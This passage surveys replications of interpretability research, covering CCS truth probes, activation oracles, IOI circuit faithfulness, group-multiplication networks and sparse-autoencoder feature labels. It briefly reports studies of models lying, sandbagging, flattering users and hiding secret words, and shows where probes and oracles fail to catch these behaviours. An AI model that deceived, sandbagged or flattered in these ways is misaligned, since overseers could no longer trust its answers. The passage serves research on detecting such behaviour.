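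If consistency wasn't responsible for the original accuracy, the paired texts are the most likely explanation. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, pointed out that Burns's team had also taken the difference between the two activations in each pair and run principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. This method ignores consistency, yet it was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, truth may well be what varies most between the two texts, unless something else in the prompt varies more. Although CCS trains without labels, the original datasets contained equal numbers of true and false answers, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when the numbers are unequal.

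The Othello correction replaced the original description of the network with a better one, which predicted that adding a vector would be enough to change a disc's owner. No better description replaced "truth" in CCS, because what the probe finds depends on what stands out in a particular set of prompts. The original accuracy figures are still sound, but Burns's team wanted a method for cases where humans can't check the answers, and in those cases nobody would notice if the probe had found something other than truth.

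Researchers have tried several repairs, including a different way of normalising activations proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), but the problem is still open. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested existing and new techniques for steering models on tasks that humans can't supervise. None did reliably well on all three of the paper's challenges. Lie detection has a similar problem. In *Did You Lie*, every activation-based detector did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

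### Reading the text instead of the model

"Banana" was an artificial distraction, but ordinary prompts can also contain text that reveals the answer. The organisers of the BlackboxNLP challenge warn that linear probes may exploit this leakage, and their reading list includes *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2025 paper by Gerard Boxo and colleagues.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, using examples in which the model was instructed to do badly. The activations at later tokens carry traces of that instruction, so the probe can score well by detecting those traces and still miss a model that underperforms without being instructed to. A useful control is to give a text-only classifier the same passage. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the experiment hasn't shown that the probe detects anything beyond the text.

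Activation oracles, introduced by Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, need this control even more. An oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. According to Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, they "generalize far beyond their training distribution". In one demonstration, an oracle identified a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word but never say it. However, oracles are also trained to predict the text just before or after the point where an activation was taken, so an oracle may give an impressive answer just by recovering nearby words.

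Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this text inversion. They tested the released oracles on the open-weight model Qwen3 32B, and designed three tasks in which nearby words would not help:

- **Predicting a number.** The oracle received the activations from just before Qwen answered an arithmetic problem. It offered "10" and "12" again and again, whether the right answer was 138 or −8369.
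- **Spotting flattery.** Qwen had changed its answer to suit the user, without mentioning the user in its reasoning. Given the whole response, the oracle scored 0.60 at telling these cases from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **Noticing missing information.** Qwen worked on a complete puzzle and on a version without a crucial fact. The researchers copied a neutral phrase from the complete run into the incomplete one, so that the words at that point were identical. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly named what was missing.

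The puzzle experiment is the most persuasive of these, because it keeps the words fixed and changes only what came before them. The flattery result is much weaker. The dataset had only ten prompts of each kind, so a score of 0.60 is compatible with both chance and a fairly useful detector. An ordinary probe scored 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, which probably inflated its score.

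They also asked why Qwen sometimes stops and changes course partway through its reasoning. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason for about 230 of 2,300 such changes. The team then removed those that a language model could explain from the preceding text alone, which left only about 100. In 15 further cases, they edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen changed course for a different reason. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of these, each time repeating a keyword from just before the end of the edited passage.

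An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. The team asked whether Qwen was hiding information about topics censored in China, but the oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen and already contained the facts. Across three topics and nine questions, it detected censorship five times with Qwen's activations and seven times without them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

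The oracles did better on tasks close to their training. They beat a text-only model at recovering the previous token. They also detected when the researchers had steered Qwen towards pirates too weakly for any change to show in its writing. This may explain why the original demonstrations went so well. Many of them used models with a secret or a quirk added by fine-tuning, and Jakkli and colleagues cite evidence that such fine-tuning can act much like a steering vector. If so, the original results are real but cover a narrower range of cases than the claim about generalisation suggests.

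Jakkli and colleagues expected better training data to help. Another team tested this in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, using text that the target model had written and tasks that an oracle can't solve by text inversion. Hallucination and vagueness fell modestly, and the team calls the capability gains "marginal" in a forum post about the work. Further training can also create blind spots. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned oracles confidently failed to report particular concepts that a linear probe could still find inside the oracle itself, a failure similar to the one with the black and white discs.

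## Replications of circuit results

A circuit claim goes further than a probing result because it identifies the components that produce a behaviour. To test one, researchers disable the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour is left. Researchers can disable part of a model in many ways, and outsiders who tried several on well-known circuits got very different scores.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

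The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this. Their circuit includes "name mover" heads. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) explains that these heads attend from the last word to the earlier names, mainly to the one that appears only once, and raise its score. Other heads in the circuit lower that name's score.

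Most researchers now use software to find circuits automatically. The software treats the model as a set of components, each connected to all the later ones through the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which gives 32,491 connections if each head has three separate inputs. The software estimates how much disrupting each connection would change the output, averages these estimates over many prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest effects.

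To score the circuit, researchers run the model on ordinary prompts but replace everything outside the circuit with substitute values. They then compare the circuit with the full model. For IOI, the usual measure is

faithfulness = (circuit's score for the right name − its score for the wrong name) ÷ (full model's score for the right name − its score for the wrong name) × 100%

If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the circuit scores it 3 points above, faithfulness is 75%. Faithfulness exceeds 100% when the circuit scores the right name higher by a wider margin than the full model does, and it is negative when the circuit scores the wrong name higher. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits with faithfulness from 7% to 348%.

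Another common version of the formula takes account of what is left when the circuit contains nothing at all. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define faithfulness as

[m(C) − m(∅)] ÷ [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is the gap between the right and wrong answers, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. Suppose the substitute values come from a prompt with the opposite answer, so the fully replaced model scores "John" 4 points higher than the right answer. The same circuit from the example above then scores (3 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4), or 88%.

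As in ablation and patching, the substitute can be zero, an average over related prompts, or the value from one other prompt. For IOI, the other prompts contain three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Zeros delete everything a component contributes, while averages and values from similar prompts keep what the prompts have in common. A component that only signals that the next word should be a name would therefore count as part of the circuit when the substitute is zero, but not necessarily with the other substitutes.

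### Re-scoring the IOI circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They wrote new software, AutoCircuit, and re-scored three published circuits. None of them had worked on the original IOI study, though Arthur Conmy, who had, helped them reproduce his later work on automatic circuit discovery.

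Wang's team had reported a faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the measurement:

| Choice | Original study | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit replaced | Whole heads | Single connections | Substantially higher |
| Substitute value | Average over prompts | Value from another prompt | Lower; the difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections |
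| Token positions | Kept separate, as the circuit specifies | Not distinguished | Lower |
| Prompts behind each average | About seven per sentence template | More | Higher |
| Order of averaging | Average the gaps, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The result for single connections is awkward for the hypothesis of Wang's team, which described the circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. The closest test of that hypothesis is to replace everything except those connections, and this gave a median well over 100%.

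The result depends on whether averaging or dividing comes first. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps before dividing gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, later argued that the extreme scores come mostly from the formula. If the full model prefers the right name by only 0.01 points and the circuit prefers it by 1, faithfulness is 10,000%, although an error of about one point would be ordinary on most prompts. In their experiments, the worst scores tended to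 occur where the full model's effect was small. This accounts well for the outliers, but it doesn't explain why the typical score depends so much on the substitute value or the unit.

The two other circuits were just as sensitive. One completes the documentation of a Python function. It scored much better when Miller and colleagues replaced the values on its connections with averages than when they used values from other prompts. The other recalls which of three sports a player is known for. When they replaced every part of the model with averages, it was right about 33% of the time, which is chance. When they used values from a prompt about a player of a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those values pointed to the wrong answer.

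Nobody knows the correct circuit in a real language model, so the team also used tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from a written program. One calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing that value with zeros breaks the program, but swapping in the value from another prompt changes nothing, because position is the same in every prompt. Swapping therefore makes the connection look unnecessary.

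An earlier comparison of three automatic discovery methods had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, but the methods relied on values from other prompts, and none of them fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues applied the same standard to the methods and the correct circuit, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the earlier comparison had partly measured a mismatch between definitions.

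None of this makes the original 87% wrong, because it was measured with one particular way of disabling the model, and a replicator who uses another way is measuring something different. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which its discoverers described it, but think that most of the other choices often have no clearly correct option.

### Two explanations of the same small networks

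Two teams examined the same kind of network and described different algorithms, even though such networks are small enough to understand completely, which should make measurement problems easier to sort out.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine rearrangements of five cards. Given two rearrangements, a and b, the network names the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, which together form the group mathematicians call S₅, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs and researchers can test them all.

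Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign each rearrangement g a matrix ρ(g) in such a way that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. An assignment of this kind is called a representation. The simplest interesting one, "sign", uses +1 for rearrangements that need an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Another, "standard", uses 4 × 4 matrices. According to the proposal, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives every possible answer c the score

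tr[ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)]

where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and tr means the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible sum.

The team had four kinds of evidence. The scores predicted from the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in their main network's outputs. The network's input and output weights consisted almost entirely of the same two representations. The team also reported finding the product ρ(ab) in the hidden layer. The network failed when they removed the parts their algorithm needed, but removing the rest did not hurt its performance.

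In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and trained 128 networks on S₅, the group of rearrangements of five objects, and another 100 on rearrangements of six. In their account, each neuron sorts rearrangements into blocks called cosets, whose members share some property. One block might contain every rearrangement that puts object 1 in position 5. They discussed the project with Chughtai, and Nanda encouraged them not to soften their criticism.

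Card 1 ends up in position 5 if the first rearrangement moves it to some position k and the second moves the card at position k to position 5. A neuron can check this by addition:

| Position k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input if the first rearrangement moves card 1 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input if the second moves position k to position 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two inputs add up to zero only when the positions match. Any other total rules out every answer with card 1 in position 5. These neurons output only positive totals, so the network needs others with the signs reversed to detect the negative ones. With neurons for all 25 combinations of card and position, the network can identify the full rearrangement.

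Over 99% of neurons showed at least some of this block pattern, and most showed it almost perfectly. Removing the neurons without it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. The team also altered the networks to test their account's predictions. Reversing the sign of one input, which should stop the totals from cancelling, reduced accuracy to 0%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs, as predicted. When they made neurons output the absolute value of a total, the networks' error fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

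Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of +1 and −1. They also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. A network that counts how many blocks ab and c have in common produces outputs that correlate with the scores in the matrix formula. The results of the removal experiments were also consistent with both accounts.

The next team found a structure that the others had missed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, noticed that the networks had learned small sets of vectors, and that each matrix simply swaps the vectors in a set with one another. For rearrangements of four objects, one such set points to the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, there is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. What a neuron receives from a rearrangement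 g is

aᵀρ(g)b

where b is a vector from the set and a is a fixed direction. This is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), which is the pattern Chughtai's team had seen. But ρ(g)b is always one of the five vectors, so the input takes at most five values, and every rearrangement that sends b to the same place gives the same one. Those rearrangements form one of Stander's blocks. An input has this form exactly when both of the earlier observations hold.

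The two teams had each described a real property of individual neurons and proposed a way for the neurons to work together that fitted it, but neither proposal was complete. Chughtai's team had not worked out how the hidden layer would multiply matrices, and the block account allowed many choices of weights, including some that would perform badly. The new account also explained why networks in the 2023 results learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so complete circuits need 5² = 25 and 10² = 100 neurons respectively.

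To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to use each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without checking every input. Their program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer scores above the others. It then calculates the most the real network's outputs could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer's margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right.

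The team trained 100 networks on S₅. With the new explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. With the block explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network. The team could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst wherever the block account left something unspecified, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been too harsh. Their own account gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks, many of which departed from it in specific ways. Their more damaging result for the block account came from repeating Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been working as that account describes, where the results went in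 the same direction. The interventions could have shown that an explanation was wrong, but passing them supports it only weakly.

### "Competition of Mechanisms"

In larger models, researchers can't test every input, so a result may depend on which prompts they choose. In "Competition of Mechanisms" (2024), Ortu and colleagues studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact ("Apple") or copy the false statement ("Google"). Their main claim was that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives.

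Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work at the University of Amsterdam, using one H100 card for just under 100 hours, including failed runs. They repaired and reused the original code, so this was closer to a rerun than a reimplementation. They found that the data didn't match the original paper's description, which said that each model completes its prompts correctly when the false statement is absent. Pythia 6.9B did so for 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179.

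After filtering the prompts again, Dotsinski and colleagues recovered most of the original findings in both models. Attention mattered more than the MLPs, and a few heads in the later layers had the most influence. The heads that favoured the fact lowered the score of the false word rather than raising the score of the true one. The exception was the claim that the model stores the fact at the position of the subject ("iPhone"), which neither the new results nor the original ones supported in Pythia.

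Ortu's team had also changed GPT-2 small's answers by intervening on two heads in its last two layers. The intervention multiplies the heads' attention to the false word by five, although Dotsinski and colleagues call it ablation. They tried it with other opening words and with a prompt that ends in a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). They also tried comparable interventions on the heads that mattered most in Llama 3.1 8B.

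| Model and prompt | True answers before | True answers after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, "Redefine" (original paper) | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, "Redefine" (filtered again) | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-2 small, "Validate" | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, "Review" | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-2 small, question | 50% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "Redefine" | 15% | 22% |

The 94% for GPT-2 small overstates the effect because the new percentages leave out answers that were neither the true word nor the false one. After the intervention, there were over 1,300 such answers among 4,329 questions. Counting every question, the share of true answers rose from 50% to 64%. Since the share was already 50% before the intervention, asking a question did about as much as altering the heads. This suggests that much of the original effect came from the model repeating a sentence it had just read.

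The intervention's effect also depended on the prompt's topic. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and nearly all of those asked which company made a product. Many product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", which probably explains why the subject had seemed to hold the fact. When the team sorted the prompts by topic, the intervention produced true answers more than half the time only for cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. In a second dataset with different topics, it usually had even less effect, though only 228 prompts were usable.

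The result on Llama may be weak because Llama spreads this work over many heads, or because the team picked the wrong ones. The team cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right. They used the "logit lens" to choose heads, a method that reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output. Earlier research had found that this can be unreliable in larger models.

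### How far circuits depend on examples and settings

If the important heads change with the topic, a circuit depends partly on the prompts researchers used to find it. Several studies from 2026 measure the size of this effect, usually by calculating the overlap between two circuits. The overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

Rewording a prompt can change its circuit almost completely. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. In *Query Circuits* (2025), a standard method found no faithful circuit for one IOI prompt but found small, faithful circuits for paraphrases of it.

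Averaging over a varied set of prompts can hide these differences. Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, as good as or better than that of circuits found for each task separately. However, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits, which could not be seen from its high faithfulness.

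They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made versions of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In one case, the score of a circuit for recalling the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when they tested it on recalling the eighth. The one-way transfers are hard to interpret, since one mechanism may include the other or the two may only share some parts.

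Even a fresh sample of similar prompts can change which connections make the cut. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that this instability was worse in larger models. One remedy is to keep only the parts that keep reappearing. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run the search on many random subsets of the examples and drop any component that doesn't get a consistent result. They prove that their decisions about the remaining components would stay the same after up to

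r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p⌋

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples. Here p is the chance of leaving out each example in a given run, τ is how consistent the runs must be, and the brackets mean rounding down. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, r is 5. On language tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers a handful of changed examples, though, and rewording the whole dataset would go far beyond it.

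The exact connections in a circuit may not matter much for some purposes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits from two samples had overlaps of 0.58 to 0.77, but the resulting vectors were very similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.90 to 0.97, and they changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. The method averages over many features, so swapping a few connections makes little difference.

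The analyst's settings can affect the result more than the sample does. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran Miller's AutoCircuit software on the IOI task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Only 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale also turned each circuit into a standard statement about its size and the layers it mainly used. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers, and the next most common was that it is mainly in late ones.

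These figures overstate the disagreement because the circuits differed in size. A third had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections can't overlap by more than 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. Because size distorted the results, Mahale also compared circuits of equal size. Statements about layers alone then differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. That is still a lot of disagreement about where one model performs one simple task, but it is much less than the headline figure. Mahale had planned to repeat the work on Pythia-160m but had not yet done so.

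Circuits also differ between models that share everything except their random starting point. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, all of which performed IOI with 91–99% accuracy. They replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from a prompt with a different answer, and called a set of heads sufficient if the model then switched to that answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest sufficient set had one head in two runs, two heads in four, and three heads in another three. In the remaining run, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

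Some of this variation comes from the cut-off, since a set that works 89% of the time fails and one that works 91% passes. But the models also work differently, since the best single head switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another. The circuit also changed during training. In one run, the size of the smallest set found changed twelve times while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

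He and colleagues also show that claims about circuits differ greatly in how much evidence they need. One good example is enough to prove that some set of two heads is sufficient. In seven newer models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims of this kind with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Proving that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every alternative, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. Halving a set's distance from the cut-off also requires roughly four times as many interventions. With only 100 prompts, the usual practice of reading the result straight off the sample led to false claims being accepted 38% of the time when they were wrong by half a percentage point.

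## Replications of sparse autoencoder results

The circuits in the previous section consist mainly of attention heads and whole MLPs. These units are coarse, since a single MLP can handle information on thousands of subjects, so many researchers now build circuits from SAE features. Others steer a model with a single feature. Both uses depend on Anthropic's claims in 2023 and 2024 that people can interpret the features and that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour to match. Outsiders have reproduced both claims for selected features. They have also found that some features have misleading labels and that dictionaries made partly of random vectors score surprisingly well on the standard tests.

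### How an SAE is trained

An SAE has an encoder, which sets how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds up the active features to rebuild the original activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, calculated the activation of feature i as

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

Here h is the vector of model activations, wᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, b is a bias that all features share, and cᵢ is the feature's own bias. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the weighted sum is 3 and the feature's own bias is −1, its activation is 2. If the weighted sum is only 0.5, the feature stays at zero. The decoder then produces the reconstruction

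ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, the direction it adds when it is active. The encoder and decoder vectors of one feature can point in quite different directions.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the average over many activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

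This is the basic SAE loss introduced earlier, except that the sparsity penalty (the second term) now multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder vector, dᵢ. The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than h has dimensions can rebuild the same activations in countless ways. Without the length factor, the SAE could halve a feature's activation and double the length of its decoder vector, which would halve that feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction. The 2023 version avoided this problem because every decoder vector had a length of 1.

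### What Anthropic claimed

Bricken and colleagues wanted a better unit of analysis than the neuron. One neuron in their small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If so, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might recover the separate concepts. They trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and argued that the typical feature was interpretable. They took no position on whether the model is really composed of such features or they are just a convenient description.

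Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues independently reached the same method and published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* at about the same time as Anthropic's paper. Anthropic acknowledged it as parallel work. Their design differed from Anthropic's in using one vector per feature for both encoding and decoding. The agreement between the results suggests that interpretable features do not depend on one laboratory's code. However, both projects grew out of an earlier Anthropic paper on superposition, so the two groups shared a hypothesis about what they would find. By 2024, Cunningham was a co-author of Anthropic's follow-up.

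In that follow-up, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed commercial model. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The researchers set two tests for a feature's label: the concept should be present whenever the feature is active, and changing the feature should change the model's behaviour in a related way.

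For the first test, Templeton and colleagues asked another Claude model to rate around 1,000 passages for each of four features, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activations nearly always matched the label, while weak ones often came from related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked these features for being easy to interpret and warned that they were not a representative sample. They also had trouble measuring whether a feature is active every time its concept appears.

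*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) cites one of Anthropic's steering examples. Asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude normally answered "Walk". When Anthropic clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum activation, the answer became "Walk across the bridge".

### A strange direction in Nanda's replication

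Soon after Anthropic's 2023 paper came out, Neel Nanda replicated it on another one-layer model, with 2,048 MLP neurons, and released his training code and SAEs. He informally confirmed the main finding: six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at seemed interpretable. About 92% of the ordinary features also drew on many neurons, which supported Anthropic's view that features are not just individual neurons.

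Nanda also found a pattern among rare features that the paper had not described. Around 60% of his features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Anthropic's main dictionary had far fewer such features (about 7%, plus 4% never active), perhaps because Nanda had used a simpler method to revive inactive ones. His rare features had no obvious meaning and hardly helped with the reconstruction, but their encoder vectors were almost identical. About 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. On one piece of text, 95% of them were active together. Their decoder vectors, however, pointed in many different directions.

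Nanda trained a second SAE from a different random starting point and found the same encoder direction, with a similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real. When he forced a new SAE to avoid it, another group of rare features formed around a different direction.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) gave a probable explanation for why some features are almost never active. Their directions never become useful for reconstruction, so the features add to the loss whenever they are active. Training therefore keeps reducing their encoder weights until they almost never activate.

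That explains why the features are rare. Their encoder vectors seem to be alike because of the shared bias b. A few of the model's neurons are only weakly active on any text, so after the SAE subtracts b, each of them gives the encoder nearly the same number every time. If that number is 0.2, a weight of −5 on the neuron contributes −1 regardless of the text, which has the same effect as lowering the feature's own bias by 1. Training suppresses a useless feature both by lowering its bias and by building up weights on these neurons. Since the neurons are the same for every feature, the suppressed features end up with nearly the same encoder vector. Useful features have similar weights on these neurons, but also large weights on others.

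Nanda's second training run ruled out a chance effect of the starting values, but not an effect of the SAE's design, because both runs used the same shared bias and penalty. Training an SAE without the bias would have been a better test.

Three months later, Templeton and colleagues published a formula in which the encoder no longer subtracts the shared bias. Even so, about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in 10 million tokens. This fits Anthropic's explanation that the sparsity penalty causes features to die and the bias only makes the failed ones look alike. Anthropic had described this explanation as preliminary, closer to a remark at a lab meeting than to a paper.

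The exchange improved the description of SAEs without changing the main claim. It also showed the value of publishing unexplained anomalies. Nanda tried to work out what the direction meant and mostly failed, but his measurements were precise enough for Anthropic to look for the cause.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Nanda's replication used a tiny model. Ronge and colleagues, of the Munich School of Philosophy and Caltech, tested the claims about large models. They had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internals, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and existing SAEs for each of its 32 layers, accessed through Neuronpedia. Each SAE had 32,768 features, about a thousandth as many as Anthropic's largest. OpenAI's o4-mini had labeled the features.

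They first looked for an equivalent of the Golden Gate Bridge feature and chose one from layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" and on coffee-related words in German and Japanese, but did not activate on a few specialist terms, including "ristretto". They then wrote sentences with four degrees of relevance to coffee, following Anthropic's rating scheme, and the feature's activation increased with each degree of relevance.

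Steering also worked. Given the words "My favorite drink is", the model normally continued with a margarita, but with a steering coefficient of 2 it continued with coffee. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop that is part of a Swedish breakfast. Some more abstract features also behaved as labelled. One for regret and sadness turned cheerful openings into sad stories, and one for hypothetical statements filled the text with "would have".

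Ronge and colleagues then looked for features that did not match their labels, and found them easily:

| Label (shortened) | What happened |
|---|---|
| References to coffee (layer 29) | Active on the token "coff", so also on "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also active on a photographer's "exposure" |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Active after "cup of" or "drank", even before "poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
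| Climate change | Active on over 96% of all tokens |
| Tennis | A coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer; 2 changed it to tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | A coefficient of 5 produced coffee; 6 produced hot tea first; 8 began to damage the grammar |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | The example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin, never a pigeon |

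The coffin case is mainly a failure of labelling. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model stopped writing "coffin" and used words such as "casket" instead. The feature's effect was therefore consistent and matched the texts on which it was active. The label was wrong because the token "coff" presumably comes from "coffee" much more often than from "coffin". The mistake still matters because Anthropic had claimed that features correspond to concepts, and this one corresponds to a string of letters.

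Labels were also poor at distinguishing similar features. Over 150 features across the 32 layers had labels that mentioned coffee, including five in layer 18. For each of those five, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten phrases that fit its label better than the other four labels, and measured how strongly all five features responded. If the labels were precise, each feature should have responded to its own phrases more strongly than the other four did, but only two of the five did so. Three features in different layers had exactly the same label, "references to coffee", but were active on different words and had different effects when used for steering.

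The steering failures are harder to interpret. Each example shows one 70-token continuation, sampled with a fixed seed. The model may be almost equally likely to name several sports, in which case any small disturbance could switch it from baseball to soccer. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how often this happens.

Ronge and colleagues also found that different features needed very different coefficients, from about 2 to 15 or more. Part of this variation may come from how the coefficients are scaled. Anthropic sets a feature to a multiple of its own maximum activation, whereas the replication's appendix lists coefficients that multiply the feature's vector directly. On that scale, a feature whose activation normally reaches 20 would need a larger coefficient than one that normally reaches 2. The shift from coffee to tea is better evidence that steering is fragile,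 because it occurred within a single feature and so isn't affected by differences in scale between features.

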